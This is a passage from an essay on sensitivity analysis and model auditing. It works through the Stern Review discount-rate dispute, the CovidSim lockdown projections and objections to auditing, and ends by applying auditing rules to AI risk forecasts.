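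Modelling choices can change a study's conclusions. In an experiment led by Nate Breznau, 73 research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Some found a negative effect, some a positive one and many no clear effect. Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli varied the modelling choices behind forecasts of irrigated farmland and concluded that current models underestimate how far irrigation could spread.

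The result still depends on which alternatives the analyst includes and how much weight each one gets. Adding an implausible alternative can make a sound estimate look fragile, so the analyst has to justify the list of alternatives just as they would an input's range.

### The Stern Review and the discount rate

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review for the British government, which concluded that cutting greenhouse gas emissions promptly would cost less than coping with the damage later. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, favoured smaller cuts at first. Much of the difference came from the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of future costs and benefits. They usually calculate it as

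discount rate = pure time preference + (weight on growth × growth in income per person)

Pure time preference reduces the value of future welfare only because it lies in the future. The second term reflects the expectation that people will be richer, so that an extra dollar will matter less to them. Stern used a time preference of 0.1% a year and a weight of 1, while Nordhaus used 1.5% and 2. If income per person grows by 1.3% a year, $1,000 of climate damage a century from now has these values today:

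| Time preference | Weight on growth | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Stern) | 1 (Stern) | 1.4% | $249 |
| 1.5% (Nordhaus) | 1 (Stern) | 2.8% | $63 |
| 0.1% (Stern) | 2 (Nordhaus) | 2.7% | $70 |
| 1.5% (Nordhaus) | 2 (Nordhaus) | 4.1% | $18 |

The damage counts for about 14 times as much with Stern's values as with Nordhaus's. For damage two centuries away, the ratio is about 190.

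The economist John Quiggin argued in a December 2006 blog post, *Sensitivity Analysis*, that pure time preference was the Review's crucial parameter. In this example, the weight on growth matters almost as much. Changing only time preference from Stern's value reduces the $249 by $186, and changing only the weight reduces it by $179. The two reductions total more than $249 because the inputs interact.

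Stern published a sensitivity analysis after critics contested his results. In *Sensitivity analysis didn't help* (2010), Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres argued that this analysis was too weak to support his conclusions. They also faulted his opponents, because both sides had changed one input at a time. Saltelli and colleagues add that both had taken highly uncertain numbers, such as discount rates, at face value and extended a cost–benefit analysis over two centuries. Each side therefore appeared to be using models to support a position it already held.

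Stern defended his time preference on ethical grounds, arguing that the only good reason to discount future people's welfare is that they may never exist. His rate of 0.1% a year corresponds to about a 10% chance of extinction per century. Mityakov and Rühl (2009) object that a rate so close to zero discriminates against people alive today. *Response to 'The Stern Review: A Dual Critique'* maintains that the Review didn't understate uncertainty and explained its main sources, but that article was answering other critics and concerned physical impacts such as flooding and food shortages.

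Saltelli and d'Hombres were right about the design, but a better design could not have settled the dispute. Variance shares help a funder choose what to study, and no study can find the true value of a moral preference. It would be clearer to report the result separately for each ethical position and use variance shares for factual inputs, such as how much damage a given amount of warming would cause.

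### CovidSim

In March 2020 a team led by Neil Ferguson at Imperial College London used a simulation called CovidSim to project deaths from COVID-19. The team's report helped persuade the British government to impose a lockdown. According to Nature's *What COVID forecasters can learn from climate models* (2020), researchers led by Peter Coveney of University College London later examined the model for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences.

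CovidSim had 940 parameters. Coveney's team, advised by Ferguson's group, picked 60 that looked important and then used repeated sensitivity analysis to narrow these to 19, as team members Edeling and Crommelin explain. The sampling method starts with very few values of each input and adds more only where a fitted approximation predicts the model's output badly. The team ran the model 3,000 times for each of two lockdown scenarios. The stricter one imposed social distancing and closed schools when weekly intensive-care admissions passed 60, and the looser one did so only when they passed 400.

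| Result | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the top three inputs individually | about 50% | about 67% |
| Variance explained by all 19 inputs individually | just under 80% | about 90% |
| Relative spread of the output, as a multiple of that of the inputs | 3.1 | 2.0 |

The top three inputs were the delay between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the time before an infected person isolates. In the stricter scenario, the Imperial report projected 8,700 deaths. The average across Coveney's runs was about twice that, and a few runs gave five or six times as many.

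This analysis also left out uncertainty about the admission thresholds and the virus's basic reproduction number (how many people one case infects when nobody is immune), which the researchers fixed within each scenario. The stricter scenario clearly underpredicted Britain's recorded deaths, and the looser one didn't match them well either, so uncertainty about the 19 inputs can't fully explain the model's error. The real lockdown also began a week later than any of the simulations assumed. Under their seventh rule, Saltelli and colleagues recommend making the scenario one of the inputs, which would have shown how much it mattered compared with the other 19.

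Ferguson accepted most of Coveney's points about the benefits of probabilistic forecasts but told Nature that his team "just weren't in a position to do that in March". By November it was using simpler models that it could run several times a week and fit to new data. In *Coronavirus*, a blog post for the Science Museum Group, Highfield reports Ferguson's reply that up to 800 of the parameters described things like the population and hospital demand, and that the core of the model, without interventions, had only six or seven. Ferguson also said the simulation matched the epidemic fairly well if given suitable timing for the lockdown.

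The two sides still disagreed about how to combine models. Ferguson pointed out that a government committee pooled the results of five to ten models. Coveney replied that pooling has limited value until someone has measured each model's uncertainty separately.

Higher deaths under lockdown mean that the lockdown would save fewer lives than the report implied, but the case for doing something was much less fragile than the headline number. The report projected about 510,000 deaths if the government did nothing. Lockdown would prevent 98% of them if 8,700 people still died, and about 90% if six times as many did. Hospital capacity was another reason to act. Nguyen (2024) notes that demand for hospital beds far exceeded supply in many of the report's projections.

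### Objections to auditing

The rules require judgement, so two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same model. Saltelli and colleagues describe the rules as a minimum of due diligence, and admit that following them carefully doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid major blunders. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) adds that not every rule applies to every model. Publishing the list of assumptions and their pedigree scores lets critics dispute a particular score instead of the auditor's overall impression.

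A hostile auditor can also use the rules to discredit any inconvenient model, since every model has questionable assumptions. In one case, reviewers listed 30 steps and assumptions behind an estimate of the cost of a large nuclear accident, and stakeholders largely rejected the model as a tool for policy. The stakeholders may have been right, but a government that discards such an estimate still has to make decisions about nuclear power, and the informal guesses it uses instead also contain assumptions. A fair audit would apply the same rules to the alternatives, as Saltelli and d'Hombres did when they criticised both sides of the climate dispute. It would also show whether correcting an assumption changes the decision.

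Estimates of AIDS deaths in South Africa, another of Saltelli and colleagues' examples, show why that last step matters. One model estimated 250,000 AIDS deaths in 1999, when only 375,000 people there died of all causes. A later model gave 92,000. Correcting the figure mattered because malaria research was competing for the same money. But even 92,000 would be about a quarter of all deaths, so the error did not justify ignoring AIDS.

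The most serious worry is that doubt helps people who want to delay action. Tobacco companies exaggerated the uncertainty about smoking, and manufacturers did the same to resist tighter limits on exposure to beryllium, a toxic metal. In 2006 critics of a proposed US government standard for risk assessment said it would slow regulators down in the name of transparency. The third rule covers both exaggerated and hidden uncertainty, but it only works if auditors check for both. Saltelli and other researchers published a manifesto for responsible modelling during the pandemic, and in Medical Xpress' *Role models* (2020) they say they are "not calling for an end to quantification".

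Greater uncertainty can also strengthen the case for acting, as when a wider spread raises mean harm in the product model. Tim Palmer, a climate physicist at Oxford, told Coveney that climate policy depends heavily on the small chance of extreme warming, and that COVID policy should likewise account for its worst cases.

### From official guidance to AI risk models

Governments already ask for sensitivity analysis in other fields. Saltelli and colleagues cite guidance from the European Commission, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the White House budget office. The EPA's 2009 guidance says methods should preferably evaluate each input while all the others also vary. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* suggests that journals and regulators could ask for a sensitivity analysis of any model, along with a statement of its purpose, funding and omissions where relevant.

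Many AI risk models are short formulas that could easily meet the EPA's standard, but the other rules would be harder to meet. Critics of the *AI 2027* timeline model did part of an auditor's job when they questioned the assumed shape of its curve.

Under the third rule, an auditor would object to Anterola and colleagues giving their estimate of extra cyber harm, $67.9 billion a year, to three digits when changing a single assumption can move it across a nearly tenfold range. An auditor looking for assumptions would question why surveys of catastrophe risk combine experts' answers as if they were independent. Under the sixth rule, the auditor would ask why Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence counts only people alive today.
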